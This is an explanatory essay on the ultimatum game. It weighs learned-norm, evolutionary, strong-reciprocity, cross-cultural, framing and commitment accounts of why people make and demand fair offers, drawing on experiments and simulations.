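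But some norms are harder to change than others. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson had participants practise a game of alternating offers against a computer that steered them towards either 4 units each or 8 for one player and 2 for the other. The participants then bargained with each other 16 times. Groups that had practised the unequal division moved steadily towards the equal one when that was the solution for players who care only about money. Groups that had practised the equal division hardly moved when the unequal one was the solution. Binmore and Swierzbinski explain this by assuming that some players are slow to give up what they regard as fair, but a widespread preference for equal shares would produce much the same behaviour.

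### Could evolution have produced the same rule?

People may also have inherited a tendency to treat strangers as possible future partners. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again. Someone who mistakes a one-shot dealing for the start of a relationship wastes one generous act, while someone who makes the opposite mistake may lose everything the relationship would have brought. Delton and Krasnow (2014) give the example of a man at an airport whom you will probably never see again. You give up a little by treating him well, but you could lose much more by treating him badly if you do meet again.

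In one version of their model, a player can pay 1 unit to give his partner 3, so each gains 2 per round if both give. Players who cooperate give in the first round and then copy what their partner did. In this example, repeated dealings last five rounds on average. Giving in the first round always costs 1. If the dealing is repeated and the partner also cooperates, giving secures an average of four more rounds worth 2 each, or 8 in total. A player therefore gains on average by giving if the chance that both conditions hold is more than one in eight.

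| Average length of a relationship | Value of the later rounds | Chance needed for giving to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2 | 50% |
| 5 rounds | 8 | 12.5% |
| 10 rounds | 18 | 5.6% |
| 20 rounds | 38 | 2.6% |

The calculation is similar for a responder with a reputation for toughness, who does better to refuse 2 out of 10 if there is even a one-in-thirteen chance that later proposers will hear about it. Delton and colleagues model generosity, but the same asymmetry between the two mistakes could make people too ready to refuse low offers from strangers.

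Each simulated population has 500 players and evolves for 10,000 generations. In the paper's examples, half of all pairs meet only once, and players see an imperfect cue about which kind of pair they are in. Players judge the odds correctly, and in the first generation they almost never cooperate when they believe a meeting is one-shot. In one set of examples, that belief is wrong 16% of the time. Players then evolve to cooperate in 87% of the meetings they believe are one-shot if relationships last five rounds on average, and in 96% if they last ten. With better cues, the belief is wrong only 7% of the time, but players still cooperate in 47% of these meetings when relationships last an average of ten rounds.

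The players in these simulations can't take account of how strong the evidence is, so someone who is almost certain that a meeting is one-shot cooperates as often as someone who thinks it only slightly more likely than not. In a second set of simulations, players evolve a threshold for how strong the cue must be before they cooperate. They then cooperate in about 60% of the meetings that really are one-shot and fail to cooperate in only 1% of relationships. These figures imply that they stop cooperating when the chance of a relationship falls below about 7%. So even in this model, a player would keep his money if he fully believed an experimenter's promise that he would never deal with his partner again.

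McNally and Tanner objected that the uncooperative players in the model never switch to cooperating. A more cautious player might hold back at first and start cooperating once it became clear that the relationship would last, so he would lose less from his initial selfishness. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues accept that such strategies could weaken the evolutionary pressure towards generosity, but argue that they would not reverse it.

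Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, are among those who have continued to question how robust the result is. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, repeated dealings alone do not reliably support cooperation when people can choose how much to give. This matters for the ultimatum game because proposers can usually offer any share.

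### Don't people know when they are playing only once?

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich think that strong reciprocity is a real feature of human behaviour, not a side effect of rules for repeated dealings. They illustrate it with a game that two strangers play once. Player A chooses whether to cooperate, and player B sees A's choice before deciding whether to cooperate. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only A cooperates, B gets 7 and A gets nothing. A selfish B never cooperates, while a strong reciprocator gives up 2 units to reward a cooperative A. In versions with more than two levels of cooperation, about 40 to 60% of second players typically give more when the first player has given more, and a similar share often give nothing, whatever the first player does.

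Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, argue that if such behaviour came from misapplying rules for repeated dealings, people would behave in roughly the same way whether or not they expected to meet again. But in an experiment on a shared project in which participants could punish each other, they contributed 95% of their money when groups stayed together and only 60 to 70% when they met once. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders likewise raised the minimum offers they would accept when proposers could see their records.

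People also respond to subtler differences, such as whether responders compete for the same offer. If they do, one of them can punish a stingy proposer only if all the others refuse too. In an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, a lone responder refused an offer of 20% about 80% of the time, but responders in groups of five refused it only 15% of the time. Group members who expected everyone else to refuse refused about as often as a lone responder. A blind reflex would not vary in this way, but a learned norm could, because people often compete for the same deal in everyday markets.

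This evidence shows that players do not follow a rule that ignores the situation altogether, but neither Binmore nor Delton and colleagues claim that they do. The players in the second set of simulations cooperate in 99% of relationships and about 60% of one-shot meetings, so they distinguish the two but still cooperate more than they would if they could recognise every one-shot meeting. Similarly, Fehr and Fischbacher's responders demanded less when nobody could see their record, but still demanded more than the minimum.

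People can adjust partly to a situation while still starting from a default they learned elsewhere. An English driver who arrives in France knows which side of the road to use but may still look the wrong way before crossing the street. Andreozzi links Binmore's position to the social heuristics hypothesis, according to which people start from habits that work in daily life and may adjust them after reflection. But this reply fits any adjustment short of a complete one. To make it testable, its defenders have to predict how far and how quickly people will move from the default.

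### Could participants doubt that the game is one-shot?

One possible explanation for the remaining fairness is that participants think they might meet again. To test this, Fehr and Henrich asked 120 participants, after a series of anonymous one-shot experiments, whether they had assumed that they would meet new people in every round and that the others would not learn who they were. Of these participants, 96% said they had.

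The question allowed only a yes or no, so the answers don't show how sure participants were. A participant who is 90% sure of being anonymous would naturally answer yes. But in the example with ten-round relationships, a 5.6% chance of being wrong is enough to make giving worthwhile. Researchers would have to ask for a percentage to find out whether doubts of this size matter.

Delton and colleagues reply that what people say they believe may differ from the assessment that guides their behaviour. They cite findings that people give less when the procedure visibly guarantees anonymity than when an experimenter merely promises it, and that people give more when shown stylised eyes. Neither finding has held up well in later research.

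Fehr and Henrich anticipated this kind of reply. They object that a hidden belief is almost impossible to refute, and that it is hard to see why behaviour driven by an unconscious mechanism would change as soon as participants read new instructions. The second objection is less convincing, since new instructions could also change an unconscious assessment. But the first is a serious problem for any version of the theory that doesn't specify which cues should change people's behaviour.

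### How often did our ancestors deal with strangers?

The evolutionary argument also depends on what kinds of encounters early humans had. Fehr and Henrich point out that being selfish could pay even when there was some chance of meeting again. If both players stop cooperating for good after a betrayal, cooperation can last between selfish players only if the chance of another meeting is above

t/(c − d + t)

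where c is what each gets if both cooperate, d is what each gets if neither does, and t is the extra gain from cheating someone who cooperates. With the payoffs of 5, 2 and 7 from the game above, t is 2 and the chance has to be above 0.4. If cheating brought an extra 12 units instead, as it might when food is scarce, the chance would have to be above 0.8. Fehr and Henrich argue that people who evolved to cheat when the chance of another meeting was too low should have no difficulty cheating when it is zero.

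They use studies of recent foragers to show that such encounters were probably common. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, an adult with mature children had about 24 long-term trading partners and might travel 200 kilometres to stay with one of them during a shortage, sharing food and water with everyone in the partner's camp. During the 1952 drought, seven groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Australian foragers had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers into camp and usually killed those who did not perform them.

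If recent foragers are a good guide, early humans did meet strangers, sometimes with a great deal at stake. But some of these encounters could affect later dealings. A guest who cheated his partner's neighbours, for example, would probably have damaged his relationship with the partner too.

The error-cost argument also works if strangers were common. Delton and colleagues ran simulations in which up to 90% of pairs met only once, although they think even 10% is probably far too high for early humans. If nine in ten strangers never reappear, being generous to a stranger you know nothing else about has at most a 10% chance of starting a relationship. That chance is too low to make generosity worthwhile if relationships last five rounds on average, but easily high enough if they last ten.

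Fehr and Henrich also point out that many other primates live in small groups and deal with each other repeatedly, but researchers have not observed anything close to strong reciprocity among them. Repeated dealings therefore can't be the whole explanation. They add that many people behave selfishly in these experiments, which is surprising if everyone inherited the same generous default. The selfish behavior is less of a problem for Binmore, since people who have learned from different experiences may follow different norms.

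### What do one-shot experiments measure?

If Fehr and Henrich are right, one-shot experiments measure how much money people will give up for fairness when they have nothing to gain from it later. In Binmore's view, short experiments show which norms people bring with them, and only much longer ones could show how people play once they have learned the game. If Delton and colleagues are right, an apparent preference for fairness may partly reflect how much evidence people need before they stop treating a stranger as a possible partner.

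A player could sincerely wish to be fair on any of these accounts. Andreozzi retells Binmore's story of a shopkeeper who could take a little boy's money and keep the candy. If asked why he hands it over, the shopkeeper would honestly say that it is the right thing to do. Binmore's explanation is that the norm survives because a shopkeeper who cheated would lose customers and his good name. Delton and colleagues also expect people to be generous even when they see no possible gain. Evidence that participants really care about fairness therefore doesn't show where that concern came from, or whether it would last if it stopped benefiting them.

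Experimenters could test this by giving responders much more experience of what refusing costs. Since most proposers avoid low offers, the experimenters would have to arrange for responders to receive them regularly, perhaps for several hundred rounds, and show them how much they would earn by accepting. A habit of refusing should gradually fade under these conditions, while a stable preference should not. But people may also get tired of paying for fairness. Eckel and Gintis suggest leaving hours or days between rounds to separate this satiation from learning.

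Even if responders started to accept low offers, they might have adopted a new norm rather than learned to maximise their earnings. To test this, the experimenters could bring back fair offers. Eckel and Gintis predict that responders will raise their demands when low offers are rare, and in 2009 they knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction. In Binmore's model, responders have no reason to raise their demands, because when almost every offer is fair, the lowest offer they will accept hardly affects their earnings.

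People may be fair in one-shot games because they are hedging against meeting their partner again. To test this, researchers could ask participants to estimate the chance of another meeting, and vary how credible the promise of a single meeting is. If people are hedging, they should become less fair as the promise becomes more convincing. If strong reciprocity explains their fairness, those who put the chance at zero should still reward generosity and refuse low offers.

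Binmore's account also predicts that people who have learned different norms in their everyday dealings will make different offers the first time they play the same game. Testing this doesn't require hundreds of rounds or a measure of hidden doubts.

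## Do offers reflect the social life of the players' community?

Students in different countries are poor subjects for this test, because their everyday lives are too similar. Researchers had run the ultimatum game with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta and found little difference. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the game to the Machiguenga, who hunt, fish and farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. The Machiguenga offered 26% of the sum on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered an average of 48% when he ran the same procedure with them.

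Anthropologists and economists together ran the game in other remote places to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In total, 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for a day's wages or more.

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to 58%, and in no society did proposers commonly offer the smallest possible amount. Responders differed at least as much:

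| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 1 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 13 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 0 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 10 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 8 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 0 |

Tsimane responders accepted every offer, though nearly half were 30% or less. Hadza responders refused nine of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. Three societies also played the dictator game, in which the responder cannot refuse. The Tsimane gave 32%, only 5 points less than in the ultimatum game, while the Hadza gave 20%, a drop of 13 points. Fear of refusal thus seems to have raised offers only a little among the Tsimane, who never refused, and more among the Hadza, who often did.

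### Does play resemble everyday life?

The Hadza and the Aché both live partly by hunting and share meat, but in different ways. Hadza hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. They share because those who don't may face gossip and ostracism. Successful Aché hunters often leave their prey outside camp for others to find, and what a hunter's family receives does not depend on how much he brings in.

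Play in the game resembled how each group shares meat. Hadza proposers offered roughly what would earn them the most, given how often responders refused. Among the Aché, 79% of proposers offered 40% or half, and another 16% offered more than half. If Hadza hunters share mainly because others are watching, they could be expected to share less in an anonymous game. The Aché comparison is less convincing because the researcher who explained the game likened it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, and his instructions may account for some of the resemblance.

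The Au and Gnau refused offers above half and offers below half at nearly the same rate. In their villages, as in much of Melanesia, people gain status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, is strongly obliged to reciprocate. Until they do, they have lower status, and the giver may demand something in return at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as support in a political alliance. People therefore often turn down very large gifts.

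A responder who refused 60% of the sum would have owed nobody anything by accepting it, because an anonymous proposer can't call in a debt. Her refusal makes sense as a habit from village life, or as a way to avoid feeling indebted. She is unlikely to have been building a reputation for toughness, since a responder gains nothing by discouraging generous offers. Resentment at getting the smaller share can't explain the refusal either.

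Henrich and colleagues consider two ways everyday life could affect play. People may develop a general disposition, such as fair-mindedness, that they take into any new situation. Or they may look for a familiar situation that resembles the game and follow the rule for that situation.

When the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, played a game about contributing to a shared fund, they recognised it as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a school or a road. Orma villagers expect richer households to give more to a *harambee*, and richer players did contribute more. But wealth did not predict their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a *harambee*. A general disposition to share wealth should have affected both games, so in this small test a rule specific to the *harambee* explains the results better.

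However, only 24 people played the shared-fund game, and such clear parallels were rare. Many of the researchers interviewed participants afterwards, and most participants did not spontaneously connect the games with anything in their lives. They may have made the connection unconsciously, but then the only evidence for it is the resemblance an anthropologist can see after the fact.

### How much do markets and cooperation explain?

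Comparing all the societies together relies less on interpreting each one separately. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews, ranked highest. The researchers also built an index of market integration by averaging rankings for buying and selling, settlement size and political complexity.

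Together, the two measures account for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The estimated relationship is

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

Lamalera scores 7 for cooperation and 9 for market integration, so the formula predicts an offer of 52%. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, for a predicted offer of 34%. The actual average offers were 57% and 26%, so the formula gets the order right but understates the difference.

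The formula does much worse for the Achuar and the Quichua, who live together in one Ecuadorian community and often intermarry. Their scores are almost the same, so the formula predicts offers of 31% for both, but Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%. This is one of the best-controlled comparisons in the study, because the same researcher ran both games and paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same risk of refusal. The groups evidently differ in some way that neither markets nor the gains from cooperation can explain.

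The 47% figure also refers only to differences between societies' average offers. A proposer's society accounts for about 12% of the variation between individual offers, so cooperation and markets explain, very roughly, 47% of 12%, or about 6%, of that variation.

These measures also don't show what causes what. Trading with strangers may teach people to treat them fairly, but markets may also spread more easily where people already do. If trading made people fairer, those who trade more should make higher offers than their neighbours. They didn't in most of the societies with suitable data, and people in Tsimane villages near the market town offered no more than those in remote ones. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people copy attitudes from successful members of their group, so that markets can change a whole community, including people who seldom trade. That could be true, but then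 only the comparison between societies is evidence that markets have an effect.

That comparison is fragile because there are few societies and they differ in many ways. The researchers ranked the societies for cooperation and market integration by standing in line and changing places until everyone agreed with the order. The results held when they swapped neighbouring ranks, but some other difference that goes with markets could still explain them. Grace and Kemp, who commented on the study, found that countries with higher public spending on health and pensions have lower offers and more refusals. With so many characteristics to choose from, some will match the offers by chance.

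Several of the samples are also very small. If individual offers in a society typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the average of ten offers could easily be off by 10 points. The procedures varied too. In Lamalera, players divided cigarettes worth ten days' wages, and responders replied to offers that the researcher had made up.

These problems don't explain away the differences between societies. A second round of experiments used the same script and payment rules everywhere, and average offers still ranged from 25% to 51%. The Hadza and Tsimane, whose original procedures had differed most from the new ones, played much as before. It is therefore fairly certain that communities play differently, though the reasons are much less certain.

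### What happened in Mongolia?

Francisco Gil-White ran the game among Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs, neighbouring herders in Mongolia. According to one description of the results, proposers tended to offer even splits although they knew that responders almost always accept very unequal ones. Fear of refusal could not explain such offers, but concern for reputation might, if proposers doubted that the game was anonymous and did not want their neighbours to think them greedy.

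Henrich and colleagues report less striking figures. With ten pairs in each group, Torguud proposers offered 35% on average and Kazakh proposers 36%, and the most common offers were 25% and 38% respectively. Responders refused one of the twenty offers. Only one offer was 20% or less, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how responders would treat very unequal offers. Gil-White also presented responders with invented low offers to find out.

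Interviews gave some evidence that the researcher's presence affected play in Mongolia, but no sign of this in several of the other societies. Gil-White therefore repeated the experiment to clarify his own relation to the money. Players who are unsure whose money they are dividing may hold back even if they fully trust that their neighbours will never find out. This makes the Mongolian offers weak evidence for a concern about reputation among neighbours.

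*Experimental Economics in the Bush* reports that Mongols and Kazakhs were also more generous to each other than to members of their own group. This is hard to explain with a simple reputation account, since people usually have more future dealings within their own group. But a proposer might also want to protect his group's reputation among its neighbours. Chuah and colleagues (2007) found the opposite pattern among Malaysian participants, who offered more to other Malaysians than to British players.

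Villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa are a clearer example of people who rarely punish low offers. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most of the villagers accepted offers of zero and that they were much less willing to punish than American students. Someone who accepts an offer of zero is not defending a reputation for toughness, at least not in this game.

### Do people in small communities play for an audience?

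Many small communities refused low offers less often than students did, and average offers were higher where people deal with strangers more often. Henrich and colleagues use this as an argument against the idea that humans evolved to treat all bargains as repeated. If people everywhere refused low offers because they instinctively treat every game as public and repeated, refusals should be most common in small villages, where it is hard to keep secrets and easy to get a bad name.

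The argument counts against a universal instinct, but not against locally learned habits. A responder learns to refuse low offers only if refusing them is useful where she lives. The Machiguenga and Tsimane cooperate and exchange little outside the family and seem to care little about what others think of them, so they have had few chances to learn that a reputation for toughness or generosity brings benefits.

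A more direct test is to vary who can see a choice. Researchers compared public and private versions of a shared-fund game among the Machiguenga and the Aché and found little or no difference. Among the Mapuche of Chile, hiding contributions even from the experimenter made no difference. The second round of experiments included double-blind dictator games in four places, and secrecy affected giving only in a small town in Missouri, the one American site. These results count against social image as the reason for generosity in small communities, although none comes from an ultimatum game.

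Self-image could also vary between communities. George Ainslie, commenting on the article by Henrich and colleagues, argues that players care what they learn about their own character from their choices, and that cultures influence what kind of person people try to be. He recalls participants in his own experiments who cooperated even though he had told them to maximise their winnings, explaining that they were just the kind of person who does that. If an Aché hunter thinks well of himself for sharing and a Machiguenga farmer has no such ideal, concern for self-image would lead them to make different offers in private. But nobody measured these ideals separately from the offers.

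### Do the results refute economic man?

Henrich and colleagues argue that their findings contradict what they call the selfishness axiom, the assumption that people seek to maximise their own material gains and expect others to do the same. Binmore's *Economic Man—or Straw Man?* praises the fieldwork but objects that economists hold no such axiom. He argues that their theory requires only that people choose consistently, and that experiments have to establish what people want.

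Binmore also thinks the results support his account of norms, in which players start with whatever everyday rule a new game brings to mind, as the Orma did with the *harambee*. He argues that it would be pointless to invent a taste for generosity to explain contributions that villagers normally enforce among themselves.

The experiments could not show whether people would abandon these norms with experience. As far as Binmore can tell, most or all of the participants played each game only once, so they had no chance to learn. He also predicts that sharing everything will become less of a habit among the Aché, who gave up full-time foraging for farming only a few decades ago, because free riders can exploit it more easily on a farm. He expects norms that give more weight to private property to replace it.

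In their reply, Henrich and colleagues say they do not want to discard game theory, and that self-interest predicts behaviour well in competitive markets. But they point out that economists routinely assume selfish preferences in textbooks and journal articles, regardless of what the theory requires. They also deny that experience generally makes people selfish, because playing the ultimatum game repeatedly has not had that effect.

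Experience does reduce contributions in shared-fund games, which Binmore takes as evidence of learning. Henrich and colleagues suggest that cooperative players may instead be giving up on partners who contribute nothing, because the only way to punish them is to contribute less. They cite an experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions declined over several rounds, then jumped back to about half when he reshuffled the groups and restarted the game. Players who had learned that contributing loses money would not have forgotten it when the game restarted.

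The restart is good evidence that learning the rules doesn't fully explain the decline. It doesn't show that people value cooperation for its own sake, because a restart could also revive a habit people have when they meet new partners.

Both sides expect societies to develop different norms and players to bring those norms to the ultimatum game. They disagree about whether people come to value a norm for itself, as Henrich and colleagues believe, or follow it out of a habit that would fade if it stopped benefiting them. Comparing first offers across societies can't settle this, because both views predict that the offers will differ.

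### What if the experimenter changes the frame instead?

Communities differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a norm by comparing them. An experimenter can isolate it by describing the same game in different ways to players from one population. In *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017) randomly assigned online participants to four versions of a one-dollar game. One version had no story, and another described the dollar as a bonus gift that the players should split fairly. The other two described a currency exchange, in which a customer changes money and a banker charges a fee.

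| Version | What the proposer offers | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| No story | A share of the dollar | 42% |
| Bonus gift | A share of the gift | 45% |
| Currency exchange, proposer is the customer | A fee for the banker | 19% |
| Currency exchange, proposer is the banker | What is left after the fee | 82% |

The rules and the money were the same in every version. Yet customers kept about four-fifths of the money and bankers gave about four-fifths away, although both could have offered an even split. About 70% of proposers in the exchange versions came within 10 cents of the fee they separately described as fair. Responders' ideas of an acceptable offer changed too. Bankers accepted 69% of offers below half, whereas customers refused 20% of offers above half, presumably because the fee still seemed too high.

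Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence that changing the norm changes the offer than the comparison of societies is. The experiment also limits what reputation can explain, because the players were anonymous strangers in every version and a banker had no more to gain from a good name than a player who was given no story. A fixed preference for equal shares does not predict an offer of 82% either.

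However, the experiment doesn't show why people follow the norm. A customer can look and feel fair when paying a small fee, but a player who offers the same amount from a shared gift can't. Social image and self-image could therefore motivate people in all four versions, with the story determining what they have to do to look or feel fair. Similarly, Aché and Machiguenga players could care equally about their image and still make very different offers.

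The exchange story also implies that the money belongs to the customer, so it changes who has a claim to the dollar as well as which norm applies. A smaller change can have some of the same effect. *Framing the ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Leliveld and colleagues in which responders ended up with more when proposers took chips from them than when they gave them chips. Lightner and colleagues list the responder's share as 64% with taking and 49% with giving.

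Some participants may also have played the banker the way they thought the researchers wanted. Lightner and colleagues excluded 39% of the people who made offers, because they failed attention checks or did not finish. In the versions without a currency exchange, many of the excluded people had offered nothing, although including them made little difference to the main comparisons.

Experiments that refer to local institutions have had smaller effects, and not always in the obvious direction. Among the Maasai of Kenya, *osotua* is a lasting relationship in which people give to each other when one of them is in need. Lee Cronk told some Maasai players that a trust game was "an *osotua* game". Lightner and colleagues report that the average share transferred was 28% among players who were told this and 35% among those who were not. Perhaps players saw no reason to give a lot to someone who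 had not asked for help. In Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, fishers and herders contributed 97% to a shared fund when the game had no local label, but 86% when Drew Gerkey named it after their collective institutions.

The same words can also affect one community and not another. *Framing effects on bribery behaviour* reports a game in which citizens could offer money to officials, described either neutrally or as bribery. In Uganda, 11% of citizens offered nothing under the neutral description, compared with 31% under the bribery description. In China, the wording made practically no difference, with shares of 8% and 6%.

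Later comparisons of societies have added more games rather than varying how each game is described. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) analysed three bargaining games in 15 societies, from American students to hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, the Arctic and Africa, to see whether differences in how much people dislike inequality could explain how they played. Behaviour again varied markedly between societies. Using several games helps because researchers can check whether a preference inferred from one game predicts how the same community plays the others. To find out whether communities differ in their preferences or in how they interpret the game, researchers would also have to vary the description at random within each community. If interpretation is the reason, communities that play differently under a neutral description should play more alike when the description makes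 clear which norm applies.

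## Could fair play arise without a record of past behaviour?

A record of past refusals helps a responder because proposers can use it to predict how she will respond to the next low offer. If they could predict this from her face or manner, she might get the same offers without a record. Fair offers could also arise when proposers know nothing about individual responders, if people apply one rule to several kinds of bargain or if chance keeps demanding responders in the population.

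### Can proposers tell who would refuse?

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as anger can benefit people by committing them to actions that go against their interests at the time. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) applies his idea to an ultimatum game over 4 euros. If the proposer knows that the responder will accept anything, he offers her nothing. If he knows that she would rather have nothing than accept less than 2 euros, he does best to offer 2. Refusing a low offer would cost her money, but she rarely receives one because the proposer knows she would refuse it.

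If she cared only about money, her threat to refuse would be empty. She has to actually prefer, once the low offer arrives, that both players get nothing. Whether this preference pays depends on what proposers can see:

| What proposers can see | Does a refusal bring better offers later? | Does being someone who refuses bring better offers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the responder | No | No |
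| Her past refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Only signs of her character | No | Yes |

Even unreliable signs of a responder's character could keep a fair custom going, although they might not be enough to start one. Suppose proposers offer either 5 or 2 out of 10, and can tell with probability s whether a responder would accept 2. If they offer 2 whenever they can't tell, a responder committed to refusing 2 gets 5 with probability s and otherwise nothing, so she earns 5s on average. An ordinary responder earns 2, so commitment earns more only if s is above 0.4. But if proposers offer 5 whenever they can't tell, a committed responder always gets 5, while an ordinary one gets 2 whenever a proposer recognises her. Commitment then earns more even if s is small.

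In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) simulate this process in a revised version of Nowak and colleagues' reputation model. Proposers have a fixed chance of knowing the responder's threshold, by whatever means. As this chance rises, thresholds rise, and proposers also offer more to responders whose thresholds they don't know, who may also refuse. If proposers always know the threshold, they evolve to meet almost any demand, as they do in the original model without its cap. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real demands would rise past half, since proposers can commit themselves too, but their model doesn't include commitment by proposers.

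### Why do experiments show only the cost of commitment?

In most ultimatum experiments, players never see or hear each other, so a proposer can't make better offers to responders who are committed to refusing low ones. A committed responder loses the money she refuses and gets nothing in return. As Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, such experiments can show only the costs of commitment. The same temperament may still benefit a responder outside the laboratory.

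They interpret Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment in this way. The demands that responders made without a record are consistent with some of them being truly committed. Responders demanded more when there was a record because they were exaggerating their toughness, which is worthwhile only if some people really are tough, as in Kreps and Wilson's model.

Some direct evidence suggests that people can recognise the disposition. In a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of players taken before a mini-ultimatum game and guessed, with better than chance accuracy, who had refused an unfair offer. This suggests that faces carry some information, but it doesn't show that proposers use it when deciding what to offer.

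People can also announce what they will refuse. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could keep 60 kronor or invest them to produce 100. The other player then proposed a split, and the investor could accept it or leave both with nothing. Investors who threatened to refuse low offers got higher ones, and more players invested when they could make threats. Promises by the proposers worked even better. If everyone cared only about money, and knew this about each other, nobody would have believed the threats or the promises.

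Fakers are a problem for the theory. A responder who looks tough but accepts low offers does better than one who really is tough, because she gets the same good offers and loses less when she gets a bad one. As fakers become more common, proposers can infer less from a tough appearance. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a never-ending struggle between proposers, committed responders and fakers. They suggest setting aside the question of how people manage to commit, because experiments show that people do refuse low offers. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

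Commitment explains some patterns that a fixed dislike of inequality can't. If the disposition to refuse evolved to influence proposers, people should refuse less often when a computer makes the offer or when the proposer had no fairer option, and they do. They should also refuse less often when a refusal costs the proposer nothing. That prediction fits the rarity of refusals in the Dutch impunity game better than it fits the private refusals in Japan and China.

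### What if one rule covers several games?

Commitment requires proposers to find out something about the particular person they are dealing with. Fair play may arise without that information if people use the same rule in several games.

Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, studied the ultimatum game together with the Nash bargaining game, in which two players each claim a share of a sum at the same time. If the claims fit within the sum, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise they get nothing. Zollman found that fairness was more likely to evolve in the combined game than in either game alone.

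A simple example shows how the bargaining game can protect fairness in the ultimatum game. Suppose the sum is 10 and people follow one of three rules in both games:

- Fair players offer 5, refuse 2, and claim 5 in the bargaining game.
- Lenient players offer 5, accept 2, and claim only 2 in the bargaining game.
- Greedy players offer 2 and claim 8.

In the ultimatum game alone, lenient players can multiply until low offers become advantageous, as happens in Nowak and colleagues' model when proposers have no information. But in the bargaining game, a lenient player gets 2 from a partner who would have let her have 5, so being too easily satisfied lowers her payoff.

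Let n be the share of dealings that are bargaining games and y the share of players who are greedy. Everyone is equally likely to propose or respond in the ultimatum games, so lenient players gain an average of y per ultimatum game by accepting low offers. In each bargaining game, they gain 2 against a greedy partner and lose 3 against anyone else. Fair players therefore earn more overall if

y < 3n/(1 + 4n)

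If one dealing in ten is a bargaining game, fair players do better than lenient ones until about 21% of the population is greedy. If half are bargaining games, the limit rises to 50%. The bargaining game has the same effect as gossip about lenient responders, but it doesn't require players to know how anyone behaved before.

The example doesn't explain why the combination is also fairer than the bargaining game alone, which is the more surprising half of Zollman's result. The bargaining game already favours fairness to some extent. In simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, equal claims evolved from a larger share of starting points than any stable unequal outcome did.

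Skyrms and Zollman (2010), in *Evolutionary considerations in the framing of social norms*, argue that such a rule can make people look irrational when each game is viewed separately. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 seems to give up money for nothing, but her rule may earn her more across all the games she uses it in. Gale and colleagues describe a person who plays too many games to think about each one, and that person would behave in the same way.

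A shared rule is vulnerable to players who can tell the games apart. A player who claims 5 in the bargaining game but accepts 2 in the ultimatum game earns at least as much in each game as a fair player does. The rule can last only if telling the games apart is difficult or not worth the trouble. People do make some distinctions of this kind, as Lightner and colleagues showed with their currency exchange, although their participants were responding to the story, not the rules of the game.

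### Does any mixture of games favour fairness?

Whether fair play can arise without a record of past behaviour depends on which games people play. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, combine the ultimatum game with the dictator game. Players choose whatever best suits their preferences, but only money determines which preferences spread. Each player dislikes inequality to some degree, measured by i, and proposers can see the responder's i. An unequal split reduces the responder's satisfaction by i times the square root of the gap between the two shares, so a responder with i = 1 refuses anything below about 41% of the sum.

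A visible dislike of inequality brings a responder better offers. It costs a dictator money, because he gives some away and gets nothing for it. The outcome depends on how proposers feel about being ahead:

| Proposer's feeling about being ahead | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| Each further bit of inequality bothers him less | 25% | 0 |
| Each further bit bothers him more, and at most 80.5% of games are ultimatum games | about 41% | 0 |
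| Each further bit bothers him more, and over 80.5% of games are ultimatum games | above 41%, approaching half | above 0, approaching half |

These figures assume that a player dislikes inequality as much in one game as in the other. If this dislike can differ between the games, it has no effect on dictators, who keep everything, but remains strong in the ultimatum game.

The offer of 41% is very close to the average in laboratory experiments, but it comes from one formula, and an equally plausible one gives 25%. Dictators' generosity is also hard to explain with the model. People in that role give about a quarter of the sum on average, which fits the model only if fewer than one in five dealings resemble a dictator game.

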